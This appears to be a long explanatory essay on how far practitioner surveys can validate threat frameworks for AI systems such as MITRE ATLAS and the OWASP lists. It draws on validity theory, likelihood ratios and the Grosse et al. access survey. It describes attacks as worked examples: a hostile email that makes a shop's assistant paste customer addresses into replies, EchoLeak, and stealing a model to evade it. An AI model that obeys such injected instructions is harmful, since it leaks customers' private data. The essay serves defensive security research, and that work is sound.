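# Practitioner surveys as evidence for threat models of AI systems

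## Threat models of AI systems and the practice of asking practitioners about them

A threat model is a statement of what an attacker of a given system knows, can do and wants. Security engineers write one before they decide what to defend, because a defence against a thief with a stolen password does little against someone who can alter the software. A threat framework is an organised set of threats or threat models meant to describe a whole class of systems, such as all applications built on language models. People who propose frameworks for AI often support them by asking practitioners, the people who build, run or secure AI systems as their job, whether the frameworks match the systems they know. An endorsement is a practitioner's answer that a framework, or a threat in it, is realistic, complete or relevant.

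### What a threat model states

Suppose an online shop runs a support assistant, a large language model (LLM) that opens each customer's email, looks up the order in the shop's database and sends a reply. In one threat model for this system, the attacker is a stranger with an email account who wants customers' home addresses. She knows that a machine answers the mail, because replies arrive within seconds, and she can guess that it has access to orders. She does not know the shop's standing instructions to the model. She can send as many emails as she likes and read the replies, but she cannot log in to the database or access the model's training data.

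An attacker may need only one email to get customers' addresses from a shop's AI assistant. Below a plausible complaint about a late parcel, she adds a few lines, worded like an order from the shop, telling the assistant to find recent orders from a certain street and paste the addresses into its answer. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026) traces the weakness to how language models take in text. The model receives the shop's instructions, the user's request and anything the system retrieves as a single stream of tokens (fragments of text), and developers have no reliable way to mark some tokens as commands and the rest as data.

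The same article describes a rule of thumb from the researcher Simon Willison, who calls a dangerous combination of three properties the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a means of communicating with the outside world. The shop's assistant has all three. Meta turned Willison's idea into a rule for agents, which are language models that can act through tools such as a browser or a database. The rule requires human approval only for agents with all three properties.

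Small differences in the system or the attacker change the threat model. If a clerk reads every reply before it goes out, the email may still steer the model, but the addresses probably won't leave the shop. If the assistant can look up only the sender's own orders, there is little to steal. A former employee who remembers the shop's instructions could word the email to fit them. These details determine whether a threat that is possible in theory applies to this shop, and an outsider can see almost none of them.

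Researchers use the term prompt injection for the attack in the example, in which text makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions. The attack is direct when the attacker gives the model the text herself, such as in a chat window, and indirect when the model reads the text in other content, such as an email, a web page or a calendar invitation. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes security guidance, defines the term more broadly. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, OWASP's definition covers any input that changes a model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend, including input from a legitimate user. Two practitioners who both report prompt injection may therefore mean different things.

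The older attacks apply to all kinds of machine-learning models, including classifiers that sort mail or flag fraud. Poisoning means corrupting the data from which a model learns. CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, a guide from a security training site, gives the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from live conversations in 2016. Users fed it coordinated abuse, and Microsoft withdrew it within about a day. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a model, often by poisoning, and triggers with a chosen feature in the input. Evasion means altering an input so that a trained model misclassifies it, as when a malware author changes a file until a scanner classes it as harmless. Model stealing, or extraction, means querying a model often enough to build a working copy. Membership inference means finding out whether a particular record was in the training data.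 Attribute inference means using a model to work out something private about a person, such as an illness, from other facts about them.

Attackers can combine these, for example by stealing a model to make evasion possible. In 2020 Microsoft's red team (staff who attack their own company's systems to find weaknesses) attacked an internal model that allocated cloud resources. According to CyberDefenders, the team queried the model until it could build a copy, searched the copy for inputs it mishandled, and used those inputs to make the real model approve requests it should have refused.

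### How threat frameworks are made

Some frameworks come from published research. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) reviews 66 studies of threats to agents and sorts the threats by the part of the system affected, the boundary through which the attack enters or spreads, the security property it violates, and the type of agent researchers have tried it on. It also separates threats that the literature discusses from attacks that somebody has carried out in an experiment. To count as experimental, a study needed a concrete attack and at least one public artifact, such as code or attack prompts, and 22 studies qualified. Most of these tested single agents, and far fewer covered groups of agents or attacks that unfold over a long time. Baek and colleagues caution that a study without public artifacts may still include good experiments. Even so,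 a threat can enter a framework because an author described it plausibly, before anyone has tried it on a working system.

For *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) assembled a technical account of multi-agent systems thousands of pages long, then prompted a generative model to reason like an attacker about each component and boundary. The first pass produced about 1,700 candidate threats, and the published taxonomy has 193 main items. The abstract credits "domain experts" with the validation, while the method section describes an initial review by one professional with an NVIDIA certification in agentic AI, who judged whether the threats were technically grounded and distinct from older risks.

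MITRE ATLAS is based more closely on recorded events. MITRE, the American research organisation that maintains it, describes it as a knowledge base that draws on observed attacks and on realistic demonstrations by red teams and security groups. Each column of the ATLAS matrix covers one tactic, meaning an attacker's goal at one stage, and lists the techniques for achieving it. ATLAS began in 2020 as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, a collaboration with Microsoft. By August 2026 it had grown to 16 tactics, 101 techniques and 77 sub-techniques, according to Expel's *What is MITRE ATLAS?* (2026), and CyberDefenders counts 57 case studies in the May 2026 release.

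MITRE's partners contribute new material to ATLAS, and anyone can submit a technique or case study. In *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, Cunningham and Dotter (2026) thank 16 companies, including Microsoft, CrowdStrike and JPMorganChase, for their part in the latest phase of work. That phase added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies. MITRE now updates ATLAS every month.

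ATLAS entries can describe attacks that only researchers or red teams have carried out. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) introduced a three-level maturity label for techniques. A technique is "feasible" if it has worked in a research or academic setting, "demonstrated" if it has worked in a red-team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic AI system, and "realized" if a threat actor has used it in a real incident. Readers can easily miss the difference. CyberDefenders' guide, for example, describes the ATLAS case studies as "real attacks on real systems", but the guide opens with Microsoft's attack on itself.

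OWASP compiles its lists from the judgement of a community. Its current list for language models, the *Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026*, came out in August 2026. *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that for every earlier edition, hundreds of practitioners voted on which risks mattered most. In 2026 the vote kept 75% of the weight, and the other 25% went to data on 6,639 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. The project leads chose this split so that one noisy year of data could not overturn practitioners' judgement. The incident data still affected the ranking. Misinformation was near the bottom in the vote but near the top in the incident data, and it rose from ninth to seventh.

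In the project's press release (OWASP, 2026), the list's founder, Steve Wilson, described the change as testing the community's expertise against real-world incidents. Comparing votes with incidents is a kind of test, but the published ranking blends the two, and three-quarters of it is practitioner opinion. Anyone who later asks practitioners whether the list looks right is therefore largely asking a community to confirm its own vote.

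The ten entries also mix threats with malfunctions. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* ranks prompt injection first, sensitive information disclosure second, excessive agency (OWASP's term for a system with more power to act than it should have) third, and data and model poisoning fifth. These mostly suggest an attacker. Misinformation, also on the list, doesn't require one, since a model can give a false but convincing answer to an honest question. A respondent who calls the whole list realistic has therefore endorsed both kinds of entry.

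The LLM list covers models as components inside an application. Once a model can call tools, keep a memory between sessions and trigger consequences elsewhere, OWASP's project leads refer the reader to a separate list, the *Top 10 for Agentic Applications*. The shop's assistant, which queries a database and sends mail, would fall largely under that list. OWASP (2025) announced it in December 2025 after more than a year of work, with input from over 100 security researchers, practitioners, user organisations and technology providers. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, report hundreds of contributors and thousands of comments, and they name a review board with members from the American standards agency NIST, Microsoft and the Alan Turing Institute. They insist that the risks are not theoretical, and their announcement gives a named case for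 six of the ten entries, such as EchoLeak, in which hidden prompts made an AI assistant leak data. It gives no named case for abuse of identity and privilege, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures, or the exploitation of people's trust in agents.

The contributors to ATLAS and OWASP's agentic list overlap. The security company Zenity worked with MITRE on techniques for attacking agents, which MITRE added to ATLAS in September 2025, and Zenity's chief technology officer, Michael Bargury, sat on OWASP's review board for the agentic list.

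### Interviews, questionnaires and expert panels

Authors ask practitioners about threats because more direct evidence is hard to get. If a shop discovers that a stranger's email made its assistant reveal addresses, it has good reasons to fix the fault quietly and few to publish the leak, unless the law requires it to report it. The OWASP list is based on 6,639 incidents, but a typical entry in a vulnerability database records a flaw that somebody found in a product, not an attack on a business that uses the product.

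Researchers can test open-source agents in a laboratory or probe a public chatbot from outside, but they have no right to access the machines that hold the shop's instructions, permissions, filters and logs. The people who run the assistant know these things, or should, and asking them takes little effort.

Researchers question practitioners in three ways. In an interview, a researcher talks with one practitioner at a time, asks mostly open questions, and can follow up on the answers. A question such as "What worries you about the assistant?" lets an engineer name a threat that is in no framework, or admit that nobody at the company has thought about it. Interviews take a long time to conduct and analyse, so they usually cover few people, and percentages from them mean little.

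In a questionnaire, everyone answers the same questions, usually from a fixed set of answers, so that the researcher can count the replies. One question might be whether people outside the company can send text to the model, with "yes", "no" and "don't know" as the choices. Researchers can reach hundreds of people this way and compare groups of them. However, respondents have to answer the questions as worded, and they cannot report a threat that the researcher left out unless the form has room for comments.

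An expert panel is a small group of people chosen by a framework's authors to judge it. The members read the framework and rate or criticise its entries, sometimes over several rounds. OWASP's review board did similar work, while the vote on the LLM list was more like a questionnaire. Nguyen and colleagues had a single reviewer, the minimum for a panel. Panel members usually judge the framework as a whole, whereas an interview or a questionnaire can be limited to facts about the system that the respondent works on every day.

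The practice of asking practitioners about threats to AI systems began in 2020 with industry interviews about attacks on machine learning. Kathrin Grosse and colleagues then used a questionnaire, answered by 139 practitioners, for *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, first posted in 2022. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) surveyed 271 practitioners to match the threat models of the six most studied attacks to the way companies use AI. By 2026, researchers were questioning developers of agents, which few people in industry were building in 2020.

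Suppose a researcher draws up ten threats to assistants like the shop's and sends them to several hundred practitioners, most of whom tick "realistic". Some may have fought off such an attack the week before. Others may know of it only from the OWASP list, which may also be where the researcher found it. It is therefore unclear what the researcher has learned when practitioners say that the framework matches reality.

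## What it means to say that a framework reflects real systems

A researcher who reports that a framework "reflects real systems" can mean at least five things. The weakest claim is that some systems give an attacker the access the framework assumes. A stronger claim is that the attack would succeed on those systems. The phrase can also mean that the framework is complete, with nothing important omitted, or that it is useful to the people who use it. Finally, it can mean that the attacks have a stated prevalence, which is the share of a stated population, such as all online shops with an AI assistant, in which an attack is present or has occurred.

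### Five claims in one phrase

The email attack on the shop's assistant shows that one of these claims can be true while another is false. Strangers can write to the assistant, so an attacker has access. But if the assistant can look up only the sender's own orders, the attack won't reveal anyone else's address.

Suppose the shop gives the assistant access to the whole order database. The attack then works, and a framework that lists hostile emails is right to include them. The framework may still be incomplete, because if the assistant also reads couriers' tracking pages, an attacker could hide the same instructions there.

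If the framework included tracking pages and everything else that matters, it would be complete, but perhaps nobody has ever attacked a shop through a tracking page, because thieves have easier ways to get addresses. Even if the attack hits one shop in fifty every year, as the framework states, the framework could still be useless to the shop if the entry reads "untrusted input may influence the model", because engineers couldn't work out from that what to change. A framework can also be useful without being complete, since a list that misses half the threats might make a good first training session.

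Grosse and colleagues asked 271 practitioners whether third parties could reach their company's training data, its model, and the model's inputs and outputs. They then compared the answers with the access that published attacks need. Of the respondents, 4.1% reported the access needed for white-box evasion, in which the attacker can see inside the model, and 34.6% reported the access needed for black-box evasion, in which the attacker sees only the model's outputs.

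These figures measure access, but the paper's summary table marks all the attacks as existing in practice and lists the figures under "Prevalence in sample". Elsewhere, the paper describes the 4.1% as models that were "vulnerable" to white-box evasion. A company can give outsiders access without anyone having attacked it, and an attack might fail.

The survey's results show that an attacker can have access to a model and still be unable to steal it. In most of the 40 model-stealing papers in the comparison, the attack needed between 100 and 100,000 queries. About 16% of respondents said that outsiders could send fewer than 100 queries, and a similar share set no limit. At a company in the under-100 group, most of the published attacks would exceed the limit.

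In *Taxonomy of Attacks on Open-Source Software Supply Chains*, Ladisa, Plate and colleagues (2022) asked 17 experts to rate several separate claims about an early version of their taxonomy. The taxonomy, which is not about AI, lists 107 ways to slip malicious code into open-source software. Fifteen experts found it useful for understanding where an attacker could get in, and 12 agreed that it was complete, but only five found it useful for understanding attackers' costs and benefits. A single question about whether the taxonomy was realistic would not have shown these differences.

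The five experts who did not agree that the taxonomy was complete may matter more than the 12 who did, because one person who can name a missing attack refutes a claim of completeness, even if everyone else missed it. Ladisa and colleagues revised the taxonomy after reading the experts' comments, which was more useful than only averaging the ratings. The ratings therefore describe the earlier version.

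### Content, criterion and construct validity

People who design psychological and educational tests have a similar problem. They ask experts whether their questions suit the subject, and then have to decide how much weight to give the experts' approval. *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995) describes the three kinds of validity that test designers traditionally distinguish.

A set of items has content validity if it covers the subject it is meant to cover. An arithmetic test for cashiers lacks content validity if it leaves out subtraction. A score or judgement has criterion validity if it agrees with an independent measure of the same thing. For the cashiers, that measure might be the number of mistakes they make at the till.

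A test or survey has construct validity if its results mean what the researcher takes them to mean. If cashiers fail a test because the questions use difficult English, their scores partly measure reading. Messick points out that people can also do well because they have seen the material before. Similarly, in a threat survey, a respondent who remembers prompt injection from the top of the OWASP list may tick "realistic" because the name is familiar, and the researcher will read the tick as knowledge of how systems work.

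Messick objected to treating content, criterion and construct validity as separate options for a test designer. He put evidence about content and criteria under construct validity, and he held that validity belongs to the interpretation of a score, not to the test itself. On this view, the same survey answers can support the interpretation that outsiders can send text to many assistants but not that outsiders often attack them. Experts' judgement that the content is relevant cannot establish validity alone. *Validity of Test Interpretation and Use* (1990), an earlier report by Messick, calls validity "a matter of degree, not all or none".

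The traditional kinds of validity correspond roughly to the five claims about a framework:

| Claim | Most relevant kind of validity | An independent check |
|---|---|---|
| Access: some systems give the attacker the assumed access | Criterion | Inspect the systems' permissions and settings |
| Success: the attack would work there | Criterion | Carry out the attack on a copy of the system |
| Completeness: the list omits nothing important | Content | Look for attacks in sources that the authors did not use |
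| Prevalence: the attacks occur at some rate | Criterion | Count incidents in a representative sample of systems |
| Usefulness: the framework helps its users | Construct, in Messick's broad sense, which includes usefulness for a purpose | Compare teams that use the framework with teams that don't |

When the evidence is a survey, construct validity bears on every row, because the researcher always has to decide what the answers mean.

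Researchers can put a number on a panel's judgement of content. In 1975 the industrial psychologist C. H. Lawshe proposed the content validity ratio, or CVR. Wilson, Pan and Schumsky (2012), in *Recalculation of the Critical Values for Lawshe's Content Validity Ratio*, explain how it works. Each member of a panel rates an item as "essential", "useful, but not essential" or "not necessary". If N people are on the panel and n of them answer "essential", then:

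CVR = (n − N/2) / (N/2)

The ratio is 1 when everyone answers "essential", 0 when exactly half do, and −1 when nobody does. Suppose nine security engineers rate the entry "instructions hidden in customer email". If eight call it essential, the ratio is (8 − 4.5) / 4.5, or about 0.78. If seven do, it is about 0.56. Lawshe published a table of minimum values, and the minimum for a panel of nine is 0.78, so the entry needs at least eight votes to be kept. For a panel of 40 the minimum is only 0.29, so 26 votes are enough. Wilson and colleagues recalculated the table because its values dipped oddly at eight panellists and there was no record of how Lawshe's colleague had calculated them.

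The minimum value protects against agreement by chance. If the nine engineers decided by tossing coins, eight or more would answer "essential" only about 2% of the time. But engineers are more likely to agree on a mistake because they have read the same material than by chance, and the table doesn't protect against that.

The ratio also doesn't identify missing facets, as the statistics website Statistics By Jim notes. It only separates necessary questions from unnecessary ones. All nine engineers might call every entry essential, giving every entry a ratio of 1, even though the framework omits the couriers' tracking pages. A high CVR therefore supports the relevance of the listed entries. To test for completeness, the researcher has to ask the panel what the list leaves out.

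For *Ensuring content validity of psychological and educational tests* (2020), the educational researcher Klaus Beck reviewed 72 reports on test development and counted 113 questions that test designers had put to experts. Ninety-six asked for a personal valuation, such as how relevant an item was. Twelve asked for facts that a competent person could check, and five for facts that nobody had yet established, such as how often a task comes up at work.

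Beck argues that expert agreement means something different for different kinds of claims. If a fact is easy to check, one competent expert is enough, and it would be a mistake to settle a disagreement by majority vote. If nobody has measured a frequency, experts can only estimate it. If experts agree that an item is relevant, their agreement shows only that they share a feeling about it.

Respondents asked whether a threat is "realistic" may give any of the three kinds of answer. One may report that strangers can write to her company's assistant, which she can check. Another may guess how many companies have suffered the attack. A third may think that the threat deserves attention. Beck's view of valuations is probably too strict for security, because an engineer who calls a threat important is usually predicting harm, and events can prove her wrong. But the three respondents are still making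 different claims, so the total of their answers doesn't support any single claim.

### The inference from endorsement to accuracy

A framework is accurate to the degree that what it states about systems and attacks is true, whoever agrees with it. To get from practitioners' endorsement to accuracy, a researcher needs four premises:

1. The respondents know how the systems operate.
2. They understood the statement that the researcher put to them.
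3. They would have disagreed if the statement had been false.
4. They resemble the people who run such systems elsewhere.

Therefore, the framework is accurate.

People who know a great deal about software may still not know whether a particular attack would work at their own company. Besides their 17 experts, Ladisa and colleagues surveyed 134 software developers about the main types of attack in the taxonomy. Between 64% and 90% of the developers were aware of each type. For every type but one, however, most respondents did not know whether they were protected.

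Misunderstandings are easier to prevent, but they can't be prevented entirely. Before their survey, Grosse and colleagues watched six practitioners fill in the questionnaire while thinking aloud. Three questions caused trouble, so the researchers improved them and tried them on four more people. They still had to discard several questions later, including one about how easily respondents could assess the quality of their training data. The answers to that question, on a scale from 1 to 100, formed a bell curve around 50, and the researchers concluded that these answers contained too little information to analyse.

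The premise that respondents would have disagreed with a false statement is the hardest to defend. It's difficult to be sure that an attack is impossible, and a security engineer filling in an anonymous form has little reason to play down a danger and loses nothing by agreeing. She may know her system well, understand the question, and still tick "realistic" beside a threat that could never affect it. Researchers could find out how often this happens by including invented threats in the questionnaire.

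Survey respondents have to resemble other practitioners if the claim is about how common a practice is, for example that a third of shops let strangers write to an assistant with access to orders. One engineer who has checked her own shop's settings is enough to support the weaker claim that some shops do this.

The other premises also matter more for some claims than for others. Practitioners may learn who has access to a system by running it, but they won't learn whether an attack would succeed unless somebody has tried it. It is even harder for them to judge whether the framework is complete, because they won't notice that it omits an attack they have never heard of. To judge whether the framework is useful, they need to have used it, or at least tried applying it to a system they know.

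If one of the premises is false, the framework may still be accurate, but the endorsement is weaker evidence that it is. The reduction in its strength as evidence can be quantified using probability theory.

### How much one endorsement should change a reader's mind

The usual measure of the strength of evidence is the likelihood ratio. In an article on legal decisions, Kaplow (2024) considers evidence about whether an act was harmful or benign. The ratio is the probability of seeing that evidence if the act was harmful, divided by the probability of seeing it if the act was benign. When the ratio is one, the evidence is equally likely either way, so it can't help a court to decide. For a practitioner's endorsement of a framework, the ratio is:

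LR = P(endorse if accurate) / P(endorse if inaccurate)

A reader applies the ratio by multiplying it by their starting odds that the framework is accurate. A probability of 50% equals odds of 1 to 1.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a practitioner would endorse an accurate framework with probability 0.9 and an inaccurate one with probability 0.7. The ratio is 0.9 / 0.7, or about 1.29. If she endorses the framework, a reader who thought it had a 50% chance of being accurate now has odds of 1.29 to 1, which is a probability of about 56%. Although she was very likely to endorse an accurate framework, her endorsement raises the probability only slightly because she would probably have endorsed an inaccurate one too.

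Now suppose the practitioner is more willing to reject an inaccurate framework, and would endorse one with probability 0.2. She would still endorse an accurate framework with probability 0.9, so the ratio rises to 0.9 / 0.2, or 4.5. Her endorsement now moves the reader from 50% to about 82% confidence that the framework is accurate.

The same arithmetic applies to refusals. With the first set of figures, she would decline to endorse an accurate framework with probability 0.1 and an inaccurate one with probability 0.3. If she declines, the reader's probability that the framework is accurate falls from 50% to 25%. When respondents endorse almost everything, one refusal is much stronger evidence than one endorsement. A paper that reports only the percentage who agreed, and not why the others refused, omits some of its best evidence.

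If a respondent doesn't know how the systems operate, her answer depends little on whether the framework is accurate, so she is about as likely to endorse an inaccurate framework as an accurate one. If she tends to agree out of politeness or caution, she is more likely to endorse an inaccurate one. In both cases, the ratio between the two probabilities moves towards one, and her endorsement is weaker evidence that the framework is accurate. Further endorsements would raise the reader's probability again, but by much less if the respondents all rely on the same sources.

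Surveys rarely give readers enough information to compare how often respondents endorse accurate frameworks with how often they endorse inaccurate ones. If 90% of respondents endorse a framework, they might be good judges of an accurate framework, or they might endorse any list of plausible names. To tell the difference, a researcher needs to know how often the same people endorse things that are false.

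Forensic scientists have the same difficulty when an expert tells a court that two samples match. *The Influence of Validation Data* (2024) uses worked examples to show that the weight a juror should give such an opinion depends on validation data, which record how experts perform when someone else knows the right answer. *Validation and Expert Judgement*, a note by the group Experts in Uncertainty, calls validation an essential but too often neglected part of using experts' probability estimates. A threat survey could begin to validate its respondents' judgments by including a few questions with known answers.

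### The case for asking practitioners

The best argument for surveys is that sometimes only practitioners have seen how a system is set up. *Improving the Reliability of Judgements*, a book chapter on experts, says that decision makers routinely turn to people's judgement when the evidence is incomplete. It describes how such judgements can go badly wrong, but recommends collecting them by better methods.

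Even Messick, who set a high standard for validation, accepted that some evidence may be impossible to get. When researchers can't compare scores with a good independent measure, he wrote, they can give more weight to other evidence, as long as they have a compelling argument that it justifies their interpretation. A threat survey could meet that requirement for a modest claim about access.

The survey by Grosse and colleagues also shows that practitioners' answers can count against researchers' assumptions. Backdoor attacks often rely on poisoned training data, yet only 6.6% of respondents said their training data was publicly accessible, and 71.6% said outsiders could not reach it. But nearly half said they adapted models from third parties, which gives an attacker another way to plant a backdoor. The respondents were asked about their own projects, including where their data came from,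 and the researchers compared the answers with published attacks afterwards. This made it harder for respondents to agree with a theory out of politeness.

Weak evidence still counts, though it may not change many decisions. Suppose the email attack would cost the shop £10,000 if its assistant were vulnerable, and a safeguard would prevent the whole loss. If the shop estimates a 50% chance that the assistant is vulnerable, the safeguard is worth up to £5,000. An endorsement that raises the estimate to 56% makes the safeguard worth up to about £5,600. The endorsement changes the shop's decision only if the safeguard's price falls between those two figures.

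The shop has a better option for its own assistant, because its engineers can send a hostile email to a copy of the system and see how it responds. Researchers can't do that to hundreds of companies' systems without permission.

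## What practitioners can report about their own systems

A practitioner may not know whether a threat framework is accurate, but can report facts about their own system, such as whether strangers can send messages to its AI assistant. Grosse and colleagues designed their survey of 271 practitioners around such facts rather than opinions of threat models.

### The questionnaire

Respondents filled in an anonymous form of 43 questions between April and July 2023. Anyone who worked on several AI projects had to choose one to describe, "for example your favorite". Four questions covered third parties' access to the training data, the model's parameters (the numbers it learns in training), the test data and the outputs. The possible answers were "accessible to 3rd party", "under access control" and "not accessible at all". Later questions covered how many outputs a third party could request while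 the model was available, and what share of the training data came from public sources such as the internet. Respondents could give educated guesses for these.

The researchers wanted people who worked directly on models or data, so they didn't send the survey to anyone who worked only with a product like ChatGPT. Of the 271 people who took part, 201 answered every question and 70 answered only some.

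The most common arrangement, reported by 32.8% of respondents, let outsiders query the model and see its outputs but nothing more. Another 25.1% gave outsiders no access, 7.4% let them send inputs without seeing the outputs, and only 1.8% gave them access to everything. The share of people who skipped at least one of the relevant questions was, by coincidence, also 25.1%.

Grosse and colleagues then combined the answers to see who met the conditions for each attack:

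| Attack | Access that the attacker needs | Respondents who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Training data | 6.6% |
| Backdoor | Training data and the model's inputs | 4.7% |
| White-box evasion | The model's parameters and its inputs | 4.1% |
| Black-box evasion | The model's inputs, without its parameters | 34.6% |
| Model stealing | Inputs and outputs | 35.3% |
| Membership inference | Inputs and outputs | 37.3% |
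| Attribute inference | The model's parameters | 4.8% |

Some of the access in the table would be useless to an attacker. In 4.1% of the sample, for instance, outsiders could query the model and see its outputs, but they could also get the model itself, so nobody would need to steal it.

### How the answers compare with published attacks

Grosse and colleagues took the number of queries that published attacks need from existing reviews of the literature and set them beside the limits that respondents reported:

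| Queries | Black-box evasion papers that need this many | Model-stealing papers that need this many | Respondents with this limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 36.5% |
| Under 100 | 2 | 5 | 15.5% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 8 | 9 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 1 | 16 | 7.4% |
| Over 100,000 | 0 | 10 | 1.1% |
| No limit | – | – | 15.6% |
| No answer | – | – | 19.1% |

Companies tended to allow outsiders either very few queries or an unlimited number, while most researchers studied attacks that need a number in between.

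Comparing the columns row by row overstates the gap between research and practice, because an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works on a model with a limit of 100,000, or with no limit. Eight of the 11 evasion papers describe attacks that need between 100 and 1,000 queries. Only 4.8% of respondents had a limit in that range, but adding the higher rows shows that at least 24.1% allowed enough queries for all eight attacks. Grosse and colleagues make a similar correction for evasion attacks that need fewer than 100 queries, which they estimate could target between 28.8% and 44.4% of the models in their sample.

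The figure of 36.5% for "none" is doubtful. The paper also gives the share of models that outsiders could not query as 48.1%, and the lowest answer to the question about queries in the printed questionnaire is "<10", not zero. In a separate analysis, three groups of respondents who allowed fewer than 10 queries add up to 26.3%, although the table shows only 15.5% under 100 queries. The most likely explanation is that the researchers counted "fewer than 10" as none. This hardly matters for model stealing, which takes many queries, but it would matter a great deal for the email attack on the shop's assistant, which takes only one.

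Poisoning and backdoor attacks depend on how much of the training data an attacker can alter. The researchers used the share of data from public sources as a stand-in, since an outsider might be able to tamper with a public web page before the company collects it. In the review they relied on, the attacks in 13 of 16 poisoning papers altered between 10% and 30% of the data, and those in the other three altered more. Of 32 backdoor papers, 20 described attacks that altered between 10% and 30%, and 12 described attacks that altered less.

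Of the respondents, 30.3% used no public data, and 20.4% used some but got less than 10% of their data that way. Grosse and colleagues estimate that at most 10.7% fell between 10% and 30%, and they conclude that researchers concentrate on the least common case. However, the printed answer options jump from "10% -15%" to "25% -50%". A respondent who got 20% of their data from the internet had no matching option, so the form may have made the middle range look rarer than it is.

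### Whether the survey supports its two conclusions

Grosse and colleagues conclude that all six of the threat models they examined apply in practice, but that researchers often assume too much in the attacker's favor.

The first conclusion is a claim of existence, so one project is enough to make it true. About 11 respondents (4.1%) met the conditions for white-box evasion. If half of them had ticked the wrong box, the percentage would be badly wrong, but some systems would still give attackers the access they need. The evidence is good as long as "apply" means only that the access exists. The claim was also easy to support, because a sample of 271 projects from many industries will probably include almost any technically possible arrangement at least once.

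The second conclusion is about frequency, so it depends on the percentages and on whether the respondents are typical. It is strongest for direct access to training data, which 71.6% of respondents ruled out and 6.6% reported. No plausible number of errors would account for that difference. The conclusion is weaker for queries, because of the row-by-row comparison and the doubtful zero, and weakest for the share of public training data, because of the missing answer.

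Even if all the frequencies are right, researchers may have good reasons to assume a stronger attacker than most companies face. A defence that stops an attacker who can see inside the model should also stop one who can't, so it makes sense to test defences against a strong attacker. The assumption is a fault when a researcher presents an attack as a danger to ordinary companies, because few of them would let the attacker alter their data directly or send 100,000 queries. Grosse and colleagues recommend more work on attacks that need few resources, and their figures support this whether a researcher is testing defences or assessing the danger to companies.

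### Why facts about one's own system are better evidence

A respondent can check what access her system allows by looking at its settings, and a colleague who looked would get the same answer. She also has little chance to tailor her answer to please the researcher, because she doesn't know which published attack it rules out.

Some evidence suggests that practitioners' backgrounds affect their opinions more than their reports about their systems. *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy* (Mink, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) reports that the earlier survey of 139 practitioners found that knowledge of machine-learning security influenced how concerned people were about attacks. But in the 271-practitioner survey, such knowledge did not correlate significantly with the access people reported. This would be expected if respondents were describing their systems rather than their worries. The evidence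 is weak, though, because the researchers ran 56 tests and set a strict threshold for significance, which could have hidden a modest effect.

A report that outsiders have access is stronger evidence than a report that they don't. Suppose, using invented figures, that when a system is open to outsiders, an engineer says so 60% of the time and otherwise doesn't know about the opening. When the system is closed, she says it is open 5% of the time. Her "yes" has a likelihood ratio of 0.6 / 0.05, or 12, and raises a reader's probability that the system is open from 50% to about 92%. Her "no" has a ratio of 0.4 / 0.95, or about 0.42, and lowers the probability from 50% to about 30%. Grosse and colleagues warn that their results cover only the channels that practitioners know about, and that the real threat may be greater.

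Among the survey respondents who said that outsiders could not reach their training data, at least 42% took 1% or more of it from public sources. Their answers may have been correct in the sense that no outsider could open the company's copy. But an outsider could still alter the data by editing a web page before the company downloads it.

A similar problem arises for the many respondents who adapted third parties' models. If the original model is public, an attacker can find inputs that fool it and try them on the company's version, because attacks designed for one model sometimes work on another. A respondent who correctly reports that her company keeps its own parameters secret would not count towards the 4.1%, even though an attacker might know most of what is inside her model.

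The middle answer, "under access control", could cover very different situations. The researchers counted a company's clients as insiders, along with its employees, and called everyone else a "third party". At a bank, a customer with a login could be the attacker. The published results don't include a separate figure for this answer, so readers can't tell how many models were open to anyone who signed up.

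Each respondent also described only one project, so even an accurate answer may reveal little about the rest of the company. About 36% of respondents were still evaluating uses for AI, starting to develop models or getting them into production. Their answers may have described a prototype or a plan, and outsiders usually can't query an unreleased model. Grosse and colleagues found no significant correlation between a project's stage and the access that respondents reported, but they applied the same strict significance threshold.

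Because some people skipped questions about access, the true share who allowed queries and showed outputs could fall within a wide range. It was 32.8% of all 271 people, and about 44% of those who answered all four access questions. If everyone who skipped an access question also allowed queries and showed outputs, the share would be about 58%.

### What practitioners misunderstand about attacks

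Interviews show why the researchers were wise to match access to attacks themselves. Mink and colleagues interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers recruited through a freelancing website. They did not mention security in the job advertisement, to avoid attracting mainly people interested in it. Nearly half the participants had never heard of adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks that use a model's inputs or training data against it. Only one had implemented a defence, and none monitored their models for such attacks.

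One participant worked for a company that let clients query its models over the internet. He worried about evasion but believed that an attacker would first have to break into the company's internal systems. In fact, an attacker can work out how to fool a model just by sending it inputs and looking at the results. The participant knew who could query the model but drew the wrong conclusion from it. If a researcher had asked him whether evasion by an outside client was realistic, he would probably have said no. But if she had asked who could send queries, he would have told her that outsiders could, and she could have concluded from this that such evasion was realistic.

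Another participant managed data science for a business whose clients sent inputs to models trained on sensitive financial data. He assumed the security team would stop any attack before it reached the models. Mink and colleagues point out that a client who is allowed to query the models doesn't have to get past the security team, and may be able to extract some of the data from the models' answers.

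The interviews also cast doubt on some factual answers. Several data scientists did not know how their company had collected or processed the data. One said that his team got it from the client "and then we train". A data engineer knew little about the models that would use his data. On the 271-practitioner questionnaire, the data scientist could probably have reported who queried the model but would have had to guess where the data came from, and the reverse would probably have been true of the engineer.

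Explaining the attacks first does not solve the problem. Late in each interview, Mink and colleagues gave participants a definition and several examples, and some of them immediately formed the same misconceptions about what an attacker needs. Correcting these misconceptions took a detailed discussion. A questionnaire can include a definition, but it doesn't allow for that discussion.

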